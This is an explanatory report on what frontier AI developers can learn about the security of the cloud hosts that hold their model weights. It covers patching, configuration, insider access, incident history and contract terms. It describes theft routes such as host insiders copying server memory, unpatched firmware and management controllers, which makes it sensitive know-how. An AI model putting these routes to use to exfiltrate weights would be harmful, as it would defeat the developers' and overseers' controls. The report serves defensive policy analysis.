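# What AI developers can learn about their cloud providers' security, and what stands in the way

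## How AI developers rent computing, and who secures which part

In cloud computing, one company owns and runs computers that other companies pay to use over a network. The customer describes a workload, which is a set of computing tasks, and the provider supplies the buildings, machines and software to carry it out. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, buy this service on an enormous scale. Google trains its models in its own data centers, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, depend on other companies for computing power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), compares two figures from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about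 $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start.

AI developers rent computing from two broad kinds of company. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud providers, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, that mostly rent out AI chips. Brackett (2025) notes in *Cloudbusting*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, that neoclouds have yet to build a long record of security and reliability.

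On these machines, a developer most needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that encode what the model can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), gives estimates of $78 million to nearly $200 million for training leading models of that time, while running a stolen one would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might get at weights, including unpatched software, forgotten copies, bribed employees and armed break-ins.

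RAND also grades protection in five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL2 against opportunistic professionals, SL3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, SL4 against the routine operations of capable states, and SL5 against an operation that a leading state treats as a top priority. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, gave a personal estimate that most frontier labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, with some well below. The estimate has no public data behind it and is now a year and a half old. RAND wrote its measures for AI developers to carry out themselves, but many of the 38 routes run through equipment controlled by the company that a developer rents from.

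### The layers, from the building up

The bottom layer consists of the building, its power and cooling, and the people who guard and repair it. The provider runs this layer or hires a company that does. Whoever operates the site also patches the software in its badge readers and cooling pumps. A customer can learn about this layer by visiting, if the contract allows visits, or by relying on what others say about it.

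The next layer is the servers, the AI chips inside them, and their firmware, which is the software stored on the hardware that starts it up. One AI server has separate firmware for the main board, the network cards, the drives, and each chip. The manufacturer writes the fixes, and the provider decides when to install them. Prompt installation can be costly because an update can mean taking an expensive machine out of service. The customer sees some version numbers at best, and often none.

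The provider's staff and automated tools reach the machines over a separate management network. This network connects to the baseboard management controller, a small computer on each server's main board that keeps working when the server is off. An operator can use the controller to restart the server, watch its screen or replace its firmware. The provider patches these controllers. A well-run provider gives customers no access to the management network, which is good security but also prevents customers from checking how well the provider maintains it.

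Virtualization software divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Cloud customers are called tenants, and tenant isolation is the set of barriers that keeps one tenant from reaching another's data on shared equipment. If the virtualization software has a flaw, a hostile tenant may be able to get from its own virtual machine into another tenant's. The provider patches this software, and the customer may see only a maintenance notice. Containers, a lighter way of packaging programs so that several can share one operating system, carry a similar risk. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a second brief by Brackett (Atlantic Council, March 2026), cites a container escape flaw that researchers at the security firm Wiz found in an Nvidia toolkit in July 2025. The flaw affected customers across different clouds because the clouds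 used the same toolkit.

Above this, the provider offers services that its customers share. Storage holds training data and weights, identity services control which people and programs may access which resources, and logging services record what happened. The developer and the provider are each responsible for part of every service. The developer writes the permissions and can read them, along with its own log entries. The provider writes, runs and patches the software that enforces those permissions, and the developer cannot inspect it.

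The top layer is the developer's own software, which consists of the operating system inside a virtual machine, the training code, and the programs that respond to users. The developer can see all of this software and patches it itself.

The industry calls this split shared responsibility. The provider secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures what it runs there. The division is sensible enough, since it avoids having two companies patch the same machine, but it doesn't specify what either side must tell the other about how its security work is going.

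The public catalogue of security flaws fills that gap only in part. Each entry has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which gives everyone the same name for the same flaw. This works well for software that a developer runs itself, because the developer can look up the number, find the affected versions and install the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers have already used. By the Atlantic Council's count, that list held 1,551 entries in March 2026, compared with 339,010 in the national database. A flaw needs a CVE number to be added to CISA's list, but providers do not consistently request numbers for flaws that they can repair without any action by customers. Even where a number exists, it marks when the flaw became public, and only the provider knows when a particular rented server was repaired.

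### Four ways to rent

How much of the stack the provider controls depends on what the developer has bought. The table shows the usual division of control, but contracts vary, most of all for custom-built sites.

| Layer | Model sold through the provider's service | Rented virtual machines | Bare metal | Site built for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, staff | Provider | Provider | Provider | Site operator, often to the developer's design |
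| Servers, chips, firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider; developer can read some versions | Depends on who supplies and runs the servers |
| Management network | Provider | Provider | Provider | Depends on who runs the servers |
| Virtualization | Provider | Provider | None, or the developer's own | Developer, if it uses any |
| Storage, identity, logging | Provider | Provider; developer sets permissions | Mixed | Mostly developer |
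| Software that runs the model | Provider, or shared | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A cloud provider has the most control when it sells the model through its own service. All three hyperscalers sell Claude this way, through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, according to Anthropic's 2026 statement on Google and Broadcom. If the provider also runs the serving software, it holds a working copy of the model weights, the developer's most valuable file, and the developer sees little of the machines that store them.

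A developer controls its own software on a virtual machine, and it gets more control with bare metal, where it rents a whole physical server without the provider's virtualization layer. No other tenant shares the machine, and a large class of flaws that let tenants escape their virtual machines no longer applies. The developer still relies on the server's firmware and management controller. A previous tenant's changes to the firmware could persist unless the provider checks and restores every component between rentals.

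A site built for one developer has no other customers, but another company may still own and run it. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy will own and operate, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The first capacity is expected in 2028. Press accounts describe Anthropic's program, Anthropic Direct, as the company setting up its own data centers. However, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the sites on an ongoing basis, while Anthropic leases the computing. OpenAI may come closer to ownership in coastal Georgia, where it plans a $20 billion data center, according to *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center* (Van Brimmer, 2026).

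### Who hosts whom in 2026

Both companies spread their work over many hosts. The figures below are total commitments, mostly over several years. Those for Anthropic come mainly from Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*, which draws on the prospectus. The Nscale figure comes from a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026), and the CoreWeave agreement from Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026). The OpenAI figures are less certain because they come from a German investor page, *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), which compiles company statements and press reports and warns that many of the sums are upper limits.

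| Host | Kind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | $110 billion | $138 billion |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | $44.9 billion | $250 billion |
| Google | Hyperscaler | $121.3 billion | none listed |
| Oracle | General cloud provider | none listed | $300 billion |
| SpaceX | Owner of a rival AI developer | $120.5 billion | none listed |
| Fluidstack | Neocloud | $50 billion | none listed |
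| Nscale | Neocloud | $45 billion | none listed |
| Lambda | Neocloud | $41.3 billion | none listed |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | undisclosed | $22 billion |
| Cerebras | Chipmaker | none listed | $20 billion |

AI developers rent from neoclouds because these providers can bring machines online sooner than Amazon or Microsoft. Those two have backlogs, Muppidi and Huang explain, while neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners already have land and power. Some deals fit none of the usual categories. Under one of its agreements with SpaceX, Anthropic took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis supercomputer with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Converge Digest describes the supercomputer as exclusive to Anthropic, though it is in a building that a competitor set up for its own models.

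The host that a developer signs with may also rely on another company to run the machines. Brackett gives two examples from OpenAI's supply chain in 2025. Google agreed to use CoreWeave to deliver computing to OpenAI, and Oracle hired Crusoe to build out capacity for OpenAI. When a developer in such a chain asks its host about patching, the host may have to ask another company.

Using several hosts also creates a security risk. Anthropic has built software that shifts work among clouds and among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier. But if the same model runs at six hosts, a thief could steal its weights by breaching any one of them, and each has its own firmware, staff and repair schedule.

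### From storage to chip memory

Following one set of weights shows the dependence most clearly. Suppose a developer has trained a model on a hyperscaler's virtual machines and now wants to serve it to the public.

The provider's storage service holds the weights as files, terabytes in total. It encrypts them and keeps copies on many disks so that no data is lost if one fails. The developer can choose who manages the encryption keys and can turn on a log of requests for the files, but cannot see which version of the storage software protects them or what happens to a disk that a technician removes.

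When a serving machine requests the files, the provider's identity service checks the request against the developer's permissions. The developer can find permissions that are too loose, but will probably never learn of a flaw in the identity service itself. The log may show nothing odd, since a request that should have been refused can look like any other.

The files then cross the provider's network, possibly between data centers. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, Anthropic describes Project Rainier, the cluster it uses at Amazon, as hundreds of thousands of chips in several US data centers. The developer can protect this traffic itself by encrypting it from end to end. An attacker who takes over a badly maintained switch could then interrupt the transfer but could not easily read the files.

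That protection ends at the server, because AI chips cannot work on encrypted weights at any useful speed. The server decrypts the weights and loads them, in slices, into the memory of many chips. Anyone who controls the virtualization software, the firmware or the management controller may then be able to read them. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that encrypts memory to keep the server's operator from reading it, can reduce this risk if the chips support it and the developer has turned it on. Otherwise the developer relies on the provider to have patched all of those components and on its staff to be honest. When the job ends, the developer also relies on the provider to clear the memory and local disks before another tenant uses the server.

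The likelihood of a theft along this path is hard to estimate. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each route, but they assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defenses, and the hyperscalers are better defended than that. Still, RAND names Google and Microsoft among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A developer choosing between hosts would want to know how well defended each one is, but it can't learn this from anything it can observe along the path.

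A developer could ask its provider about security, but the Atlantic Council brief of March 2026, which calls for new disclosure policy, concludes that the companies behind the most important AI models "lack the ability to demand transparency from the infrastructure they depend on." Brackett supports this by citing the absence of any general duty to disclose and the scarcity of AI chips, which may push buyers to put quick access ahead of security. The brief cites no case in which a developer asked and a provider refused. Its claim is also surprising, since customers this large should be able to get answers. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and chips through 2045 and largely cannot back out. Anthropic therefore had most of whatever leverage that spending gives it before it signed.

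## What a developer needs to know about its provider's security

A customer with that much leverage still has to decide what to ask for. It can start with its own promises, because a developer that promises to protect its weights is also making a promise about machines it does not run. Anthropic's promises are public and detailed enough for outsiders to argue over line by line. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's stronger models need the level called ASL-3. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the original policy required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.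 While that version was in force, Claude's weights were running in Amazon's and Google's data centers, and were about to run in Microsoft's too.

### The dispute over who is an insider

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its security pledge. His argument starts with the pledge's wording. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it named corporate espionage teams among those attackers. A corporate espionage team could work for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the pledge would cover theft by those companies too.

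Claude was on sale in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer the model too. Habryka inferred that the weights were in many ordinary data centers, without the precautions of a high-security government cloud. Anthropic probably had no cameras there and no entry logs it could trust. If a senior executive at the cloud provider ordered a theft, the team carrying it out could alter a log, or redirect the traffic for setting up a new server to a machine it chose. It could then spend as long as it liked with the hardware. Someone with unlimited physical access to a machine running the model can usually copy its memory, which holds the weights. Habryka cited Anthropic's own white paper on confidential inference, which describes defenses against this kind of attack. Most of these defenses were not yet standard in data centers.

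Two exclusions in Anthropic's policy might have answered Habryka's criticism, but he rejected both. The first covered about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks on unknown flaws. A host's own staff would not need such an attack, and if Amazon and Google count as such groups, it is hard to limit the list to ten. The second covered "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, which would leave out a host's staff.

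Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in the comments that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a host could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly by email that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. This is a different defense from the one in his public comment, since it relies on which attackers Anthropic had promised to stop rather than on how strong the protections are.

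Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, openly took the second position. He called the scenario out of scope and doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners. He found it natural to count people at a host as insiders, and cited CISA's definition of insider threats. With models of that time, he worried mainly about terrorists and small groups, and he thought a theft by Amazon or Google would add little to that danger. Habryka answered that this reading would expand the excluded group to perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 people, when most readers would imagine 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought the group would include fewer people from the hosts than from Anthropic, because few people at the hosts have authorized access to the weights.

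The policy's wording, however, concerned access to *systems that process* weights, which a data center manager may have without permission to open the files on them. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves, and said he had asked around but still did not know why the policy used the broader phrase. On his narrower reading, a technician who can reach the machine but has no authority over the weights is not an excluded insider. Anthropic's promise would therefore cover that technician, and it would matter a great deal whether such a person could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult, though he was not personally confident of it, while Habryka guessed that it would not be very difficult.

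Another commenter offered evidence for Karnofsky's side. Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that its own operators can't access customer data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with physical access to the hardware have a long record of getting past such designs. The evidence also covers only one host. Two well-informed people, one of them an employee of the developer, were therefore left guessing about a fact that the hosts are best placed to know.

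Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies has a team able to carry out such a theft at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that executives would be risking prison and permanent damage to the company. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which managers took a similar risk for what he saw as a smaller gain. Hodak's argument about motive is more persuasive, but it doesn't apply as well to a bribed technician, who would have the same physical access and less reason to protect the company. A developer would need the same facts to judge either risk.

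### What Anthropic claims now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and began publishing regular reports on its risks. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), describes a program to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, again including corporate espionage. The program does not cover state programs that target Anthropic specifically, the few groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky had said he would press for clearer wording, but the definition of a sophisticated insider kept the phrase about systems that process weights, and Anthropic did not say whether a host's employees count as insiders.

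The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, explains the exclusion on the grounds that, in Anthropic's view, the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of stealing a model does not change the risk much. This favors Habryka's reading, because "employees" most naturally means Anthropic's own, whom the company can count and vet. It cannot count or vet Amazon's or Microsoft's staff without those companies' help.

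The February report lists ten controls on weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that copying terabytes takes time and attracts notice. A second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights. Staff devices run only approved software, and staff log in with hardware keys from devices that Anthropic manages. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network. Anthropic also separates its networks, blocks the storing of weights outside its perimeter, and collects its logs in one place to look for anomalies. These are sensible defenses against a thief who comes in through Anthropic, but they do much less against one who comes in through the host. Some of them also depend on the host, such as the storage restriction, which relies on the cloud's own policy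 software.

In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but warns that it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. Security at roughly RAND's SL4 appears only in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In those recommendations, Anthropic also writes that rival developers would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. No such regime exists, and Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, which compete with it through AI models of their own.

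One clause in Anthropic's policy does apply to its dealings with cloud providers. It requires a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic does not specify what the officer must learn about a partner's security before approving a deal.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarizes the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic wrote there that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet hold off sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered flaws. It also gave reasons why the problem will grow, including that new computing is coming online "across providers at uneven security maturity", in the blogger's wording. If the paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic has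 formed some view of how its hosts compare, though it has not published the basis for that view. The report repeats the list of ten controls, this time with caveats on six. Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the caveats concern a host. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was blunt about the continued exclusion of states, given that Anthropic now has an internal model more capable than any it sells.

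Anthropic is meanwhile taking on more of the layers itself. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) added work on the physical security of data centers and on "platform security", citing its own data center program and its growing use of bare metal. It aims to finish a strong majority of the items on its internal list by July 2027.

### What the law requires, and of whom

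GovAI notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the first laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, but unauthorized access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer whose weights leaked through a host's unpatched server might therefore have nothing to report under that heading if nobody was hurt.

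New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators reworked it along Californian lines, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

European rules address the hardware more directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more detailed. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and keep a register of all devices and locations where weights are stored. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

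All these duties fall on the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have duties for models they train, but none of the three texts regulates them as hosts of other developers' models. The texts affect hosts indirectly. For example, a developer that has signed the Code can hardly keep a complete register of devices if its provider's storage service spreads copies over disks that the developer cannot identify. The developer has to either get that information by contract or define "device" loosely enough that naming a cloud region is sufficient.

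### Four kinds of information

A developer needs to know how its cloud provider patches its machines, how it configures them, who can access them, and what has gone wrong before. The intervals in the table are estimates based on how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date and how quickly a developer could act on it.

| Information | Data wanted | How fresh | Decision it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
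| Patching | Firmware and software versions on each machine that holds weights; known flaws still open; repair date for each | Daily, or within hours if attackers are already using the flaw | Which machines may load the weights |
| Configuration | Settings for network separation, firmware checks, memory encryption and disk disposal; encryption algorithms in use | At signing, then before each significant change | Which hosts and features to use; what the developer should encrypt itself |
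| Access | Number and roles of people who can touch or log in to the machines, subcontractors included; a record of each visit and login | Staff numbers monthly; visits and logins within the hour | Whether to plan for theft by the host's staff; whether to investigate a visit |
| Incident history | Breaches, near misses and failed controls, with dates of start, discovery and repair | Current incidents within a day; past ones at signing and each year | Whether to replace keys, withdraw weights or inform regulators; whether to renew |

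None of this requires the host to hand over its source code or the names of other customers. A competent operator already collects much of this information for its own use.

### Patching, machine by machine

Developers already apply a strict patching rule to equipment they control. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists controls that the company planned in October 2024. One was to restrict any employee device that had fallen behind on critical updates until it was patched. To apply the same rule to a rented server, Anthropic would need to know that server's patch status. Providers that report on patching at all find it easier to give a figure for the whole fleet, but an example with invented numbers shows how little such a figure helps.

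Suppose a provider has repaired 95 percent of its servers against a serious firmware flaw, and a developer's weights sit on 1,000 servers picked at random from a very large fleet. The expected number of unrepaired servers among them is 5 percent of 1,000, or 50. Luck would move the true number a little, usually to somewhere between 36 and 64. The chance that all 1,000 are repaired is 0.95 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

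0.95^1000 ≈ 5 × 10^−23

That is effectively zero. The provider would have to repair 99.93 percent of the fleet to have a 50 percent chance that every server is safe.

Dividing a model among servers gives limited protection, because a thief can take each part from a different copy. If each copy fills four servers, the 1,000 servers hold 250 copies. Each quarter of the model is then on 250 machines, of which 12 or 13 are likely to be unpatched. The thief still has to reach the flawed component on each machine, and a well-separated management network may prevent that. An unpatched server gives an attacker an opening, but it does not mean that a theft has happened.

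The fleet-wide average is even less useful because a developer's servers are not a random sample of the fleet. Providers often repair servers in batches, by site or hardware model, and may repair costly AI servers later than others. In a fleet of 100,000 servers, a repair rate of 95 percent leaves 5,000 unrepaired. Those could include all 1,000 of the developer's servers or none of them, and the provider would report the same rate either way.

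A developer needs to know when servers were repaired as well as what percentage have been. The exposure window is the time between the moment attackers can exploit a flaw and the moment a given machine is repaired. Suppose attackers can use a flaw from March 1, and the provider has repaired 95 percent of its servers by March 11 and the rest by March 31. The provider can truthfully say it fixed nearly everything in ten days, but the window for the last servers is 30 days. If the developer uses 1,000 servers and 50 are still unrepaired on March 11, a list of those machines would let it move its weights off them and do without 5 percent of its capacity for 20 days. Without the list, it can only shut down all 1,000 or keep running with some still exposed.

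The start of the window can also be hidden. When a flaw is in software that only the provider runs, and the provider doesn't request a CVE number for it, the developer doesn't know to ask about it. A useful patching report would therefore include flaws without CVE numbers. It could identify them only by component and severity, which is enough for the developer to decide where to put the weights but of limited use to an attacker.

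### Configuration and the list of algorithms

A fully patched machine can still be easy to break into if the provider has set it up badly. A developer would want to know whether a tenant's network can reach the management controllers, whether servers refuse firmware that lacks a valid signature, and whether memory encryption is on. For storage, it needs to know where the service keeps backup copies and what happens to a disk that fails. Such settings change less often than patch levels, so a full description when the contract is signed and a notice before each significant change would usually be enough. The notice has to come before the change because once a provider has joined two networks, for example, the developer's weights are already exposed to whatever is on the other network.

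The developer can act on these answers. If a link between two data centers is weakly protected, the developer can add its own encryption. If servers accept unsigned firmware, it can insist on machines that no other tenant has used, or move its most valuable model to another provider. In its 2024 list, Anthropic also planned regular audits of its cloud environments for configuration mistakes. Such audits cover only the settings that a customer can see and change, not the systems that the provider controls.

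Encryption algorithms are an easy part of the configuration to overlook, but they became suddenly important in December 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. On December 2, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch as well. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery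 is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to the news service The Record.

Anthropic and OpenAI can replace the algorithms in their own software, but their hosts control much of the cryptography that protects their weights. The host's storage service encrypts the files, and its key service protects the keys. Its network equipment may encrypt traffic between buildings. Its servers check signatures on new firmware, and its staff use certificates to log in to the management controllers. A developer that finishes replacing its own algorithms in June 2027 could still be relying on an old one in any of these places.

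A developer needs each host to list the algorithm and key length used in each service, what that service protects, and when the host plans to replace the algorithm. The host can draw up this list without knowing which algorithms are weak. Encryption on links that carry whole copies of a model should be replaced early, because someone who records the traffic today can decrypt it later, once a method becomes available. Firmware signatures may take the longest to replace, because some chips have the checking key built in and a software update cannot change it. A developer that learns which chips these are before signing its next lease could exclude them.

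### Who can reach the machines

Habryka and Karnofsky argued largely about a headcount that neither of them had, and a host could supply it without naming anyone. A developer would want to know how many people can physically touch the servers that hold its weights, how many can log in to the management network, and how many can approve temporary access for others. It would also want to know how the host vets these people and whether one person can act alone. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights on its own side, so it is reasonable to ask whether a technician at the host also needs a second person's approval.

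The count has to include subcontractors. When Google relies on CoreWeave to supply computing for OpenAI, or Oracle hires Crusoe, the people who handle the servers may work for a company that has no contract with the developer.

Staff numbers change slowly, but a record of visits and logins is useful only if it arrives quickly. If a technician opens a server at two in the morning without a repair ticket, and the developer hears about it within the hour, it can take the weights off that server and replace the keys it held. If the report comes at the end of the quarter, those steps will probably be too late to help much.

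Habryka raised a problem that no contract can solve, which is that the host writes the log. Anthropic would have little ability to confirm that the cameras cover the right room, or that the machine in the log is the one with the weights. A log can therefore help catch a disloyal technician whose employer is honest, but it gives little protection against an executive who has ordered the theft. A developer worried about that needs a different host, or hardware from which the operator can't extract secrets.

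### Incident history

A host's past incidents show how reliable the other three kinds of information are during an actual incident. A useful record gives the dates when each incident began, when the host noticed it, when the host told customers, and when the host finished repairs. Separate dates show whether the host was slow to notice an intruder or slow to rebuild afterward, which are different problems.

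An incident at Anthropic shows why these dates need to be kept apart. In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several Claude models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. No weights were involved. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Earlier notice from the vendors might have shortened that access by days, whereas a faster response could have shortened it by 90 minutes at most.

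The record should also include controls that failed without any known breach. The same post reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's feedback vendors ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. A host can have the same kind of failure, for example if an error stops the access log for a row of servers. The host could then truthfully tell its customers that it knows of no unauthorized access. The developer would need to know about the missing log to judge how far to trust that assurance.

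The developer needs to hear about an ongoing incident within about a day, even if the host still knows little. The developer can then replace credentials, move the weights and start searching its own logs before they expire. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting to regulators doesn't make hosts disclose faster, because it starts only when the developer becomes aware of the breach. A host that stays silent for a month therefore delays the report by a month without putting the developer in violation.

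### A model for the request

A developer could take the language for such requests from the SL5 standard, which Thiergart's task force is developing. The standard includes controls for purchasing, numbered as in NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Four of these purchasing controls fit a cloud contract well.

SA-4 requires the buyer to state in the purchase contract its security needs, the documents it expects, and the conditions for accepting delivery. A frontier developer could use it to make the list of algorithms and the patching reports contractual requirements. SA-11 requires the supplier to test its own product, produce evidence of the results, and follow a process for fixing any flaws found. (The catalogue calls the supplier "the developer", which here means the cloud provider.) The evidence makes the control valuable, because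 without it the customer would have only the provider's promise to test.

SR-3(3) requires the same terms to be included in contracts with subcontractors. Oracle would have to put OpenAI's requirements into its own agreement with Crusoe, and Crusoe's staff, who work on the racks, would have to answer the same questions as Oracle. SR-5(2) requires an assessment before the buyer selects or accepts a system, and again before a modification or update. For a rented cluster, that would mean an inspection before any weights arrive and another before the host changes its virtualization software or installs a new generation of servers.

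SL5 is far above what any frontier developer has reached, but its purchasing rules are not necessarily premature, because they are among its cheaper parts and government buyers have long worked from the same catalogue. Their main weakness is that the information they provide goes out of date. An assessment before each update describes the system only on the day of the assessment, so it won't show which 50 servers are unrepaired today. A developer that wants a daily list has to specify one under SA-4 and get the provider to agree.

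## What cloud contracts grant and what they withhold

A developer that wants a daily list of unrepaired servers, or notice of a break-in within a day, needs the provider to promise it in a contract. Most cloud customers accept the provider's published terms rather than negotiate their own. These terms usually consist of a customer agreement, which covers payment, liability and termination, and a data processing addendum, which covers security, breaches and audits. European privacy law requires such an addendum when a provider handles personal data for a customer, so providers wrote these addenda mainly to protect personal data, and they fit model weights less well.

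The table compares the three hyperscalers' terms. Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026) last updated its *AWS Customer Agreement* in June 2026. The AWS entries on breaches and audits come from the *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Addendum*, which AWS (2025) wrote for a separate group of data centers inside the EU. Its wording is not specific to Europe. AWS's *Data Processing Addendum* (2016) limits "customer data" in the same way, and Law Insider, a database of contract clauses, lists 11 contracts with the same passage on what a breach notice will include. The Microsoft entries come from the *Products and Services Data Protection Addendum* that Microsoft (2025) issued in April 2025. The latest edition from Microsoft (2026) is dated November 2026, so some details may have changed. The Google entries come mostly from Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*.

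| Term | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that the breach notice covers | Personal data | All data and software the customer provides | All customer data |
| What triggers a notice | A breach of AWS's security that leads to loss or alteration of the data, or unauthorized access to it | The same outcome, while Microsoft is processing the data | The same outcome, on systems that Google manages or controls |
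| Deadline | "Without undue delay" once AWS is aware | "Promptly and without undue delay" once Microsoft is aware | "Promptly and without undue delay" once Google is aware |
| Contents of the notice | What AWS is "able to disclose" | "Detailed information" | Nature of the incident, resources affected, response, advice, contact |
| Customer's own audit | Customer instructs AWS to run AWS's usual audit | By an independent firm, if data protection law requires more than the existing reports | By the customer or its auditor, if privacy law requires it |
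| Security reports | Only under a non-disclosure agreement | Confidential, with limits on passing them on | Open to the customer, with conditions for passing them on |
| Changes to terms | Customer agreement can change at any time | Fixed during a subscription, with exceptions | Addendum can change if security does not materially fall |
| Liability | 12 months' fees for the service at fault; nothing for the value of content | Set in the customer's main agreement | 12 months' fees for the services concerned |

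### The security that each provider promises

AWS promises to take "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". Content includes data and software of any kind, so it covers model weights. But AWS supplies its services "as is", does not warrant that content will be secure, and states that its security promise does not limit this disclaimer. A theft of weights would therefore not be enough to prove that AWS had broken the contract. The developer would have to show that AWS's measures were unreasonable, and AWS would hold most of the evidence.

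The providers' lists of security measures are more informative. According to Google's list, when a technician removes a disk, Google erases it in several steps, has at least two independent validators check the result, and logs the disk by serial number. If a broken disk can't be erased, Google stores it securely until it can be destroyed. An employee who wants a key card for a data center needs approval from both a manager and the data center's director. Google keeps camera footage for up to 30 days, so a developer who hears about a suspicious visit six weeks later can no longer ask to see it. Google also allows itself up to 180 days to remove data a customer has deleted, so a deleted copy of a model could remain on Google's disks for half a year.

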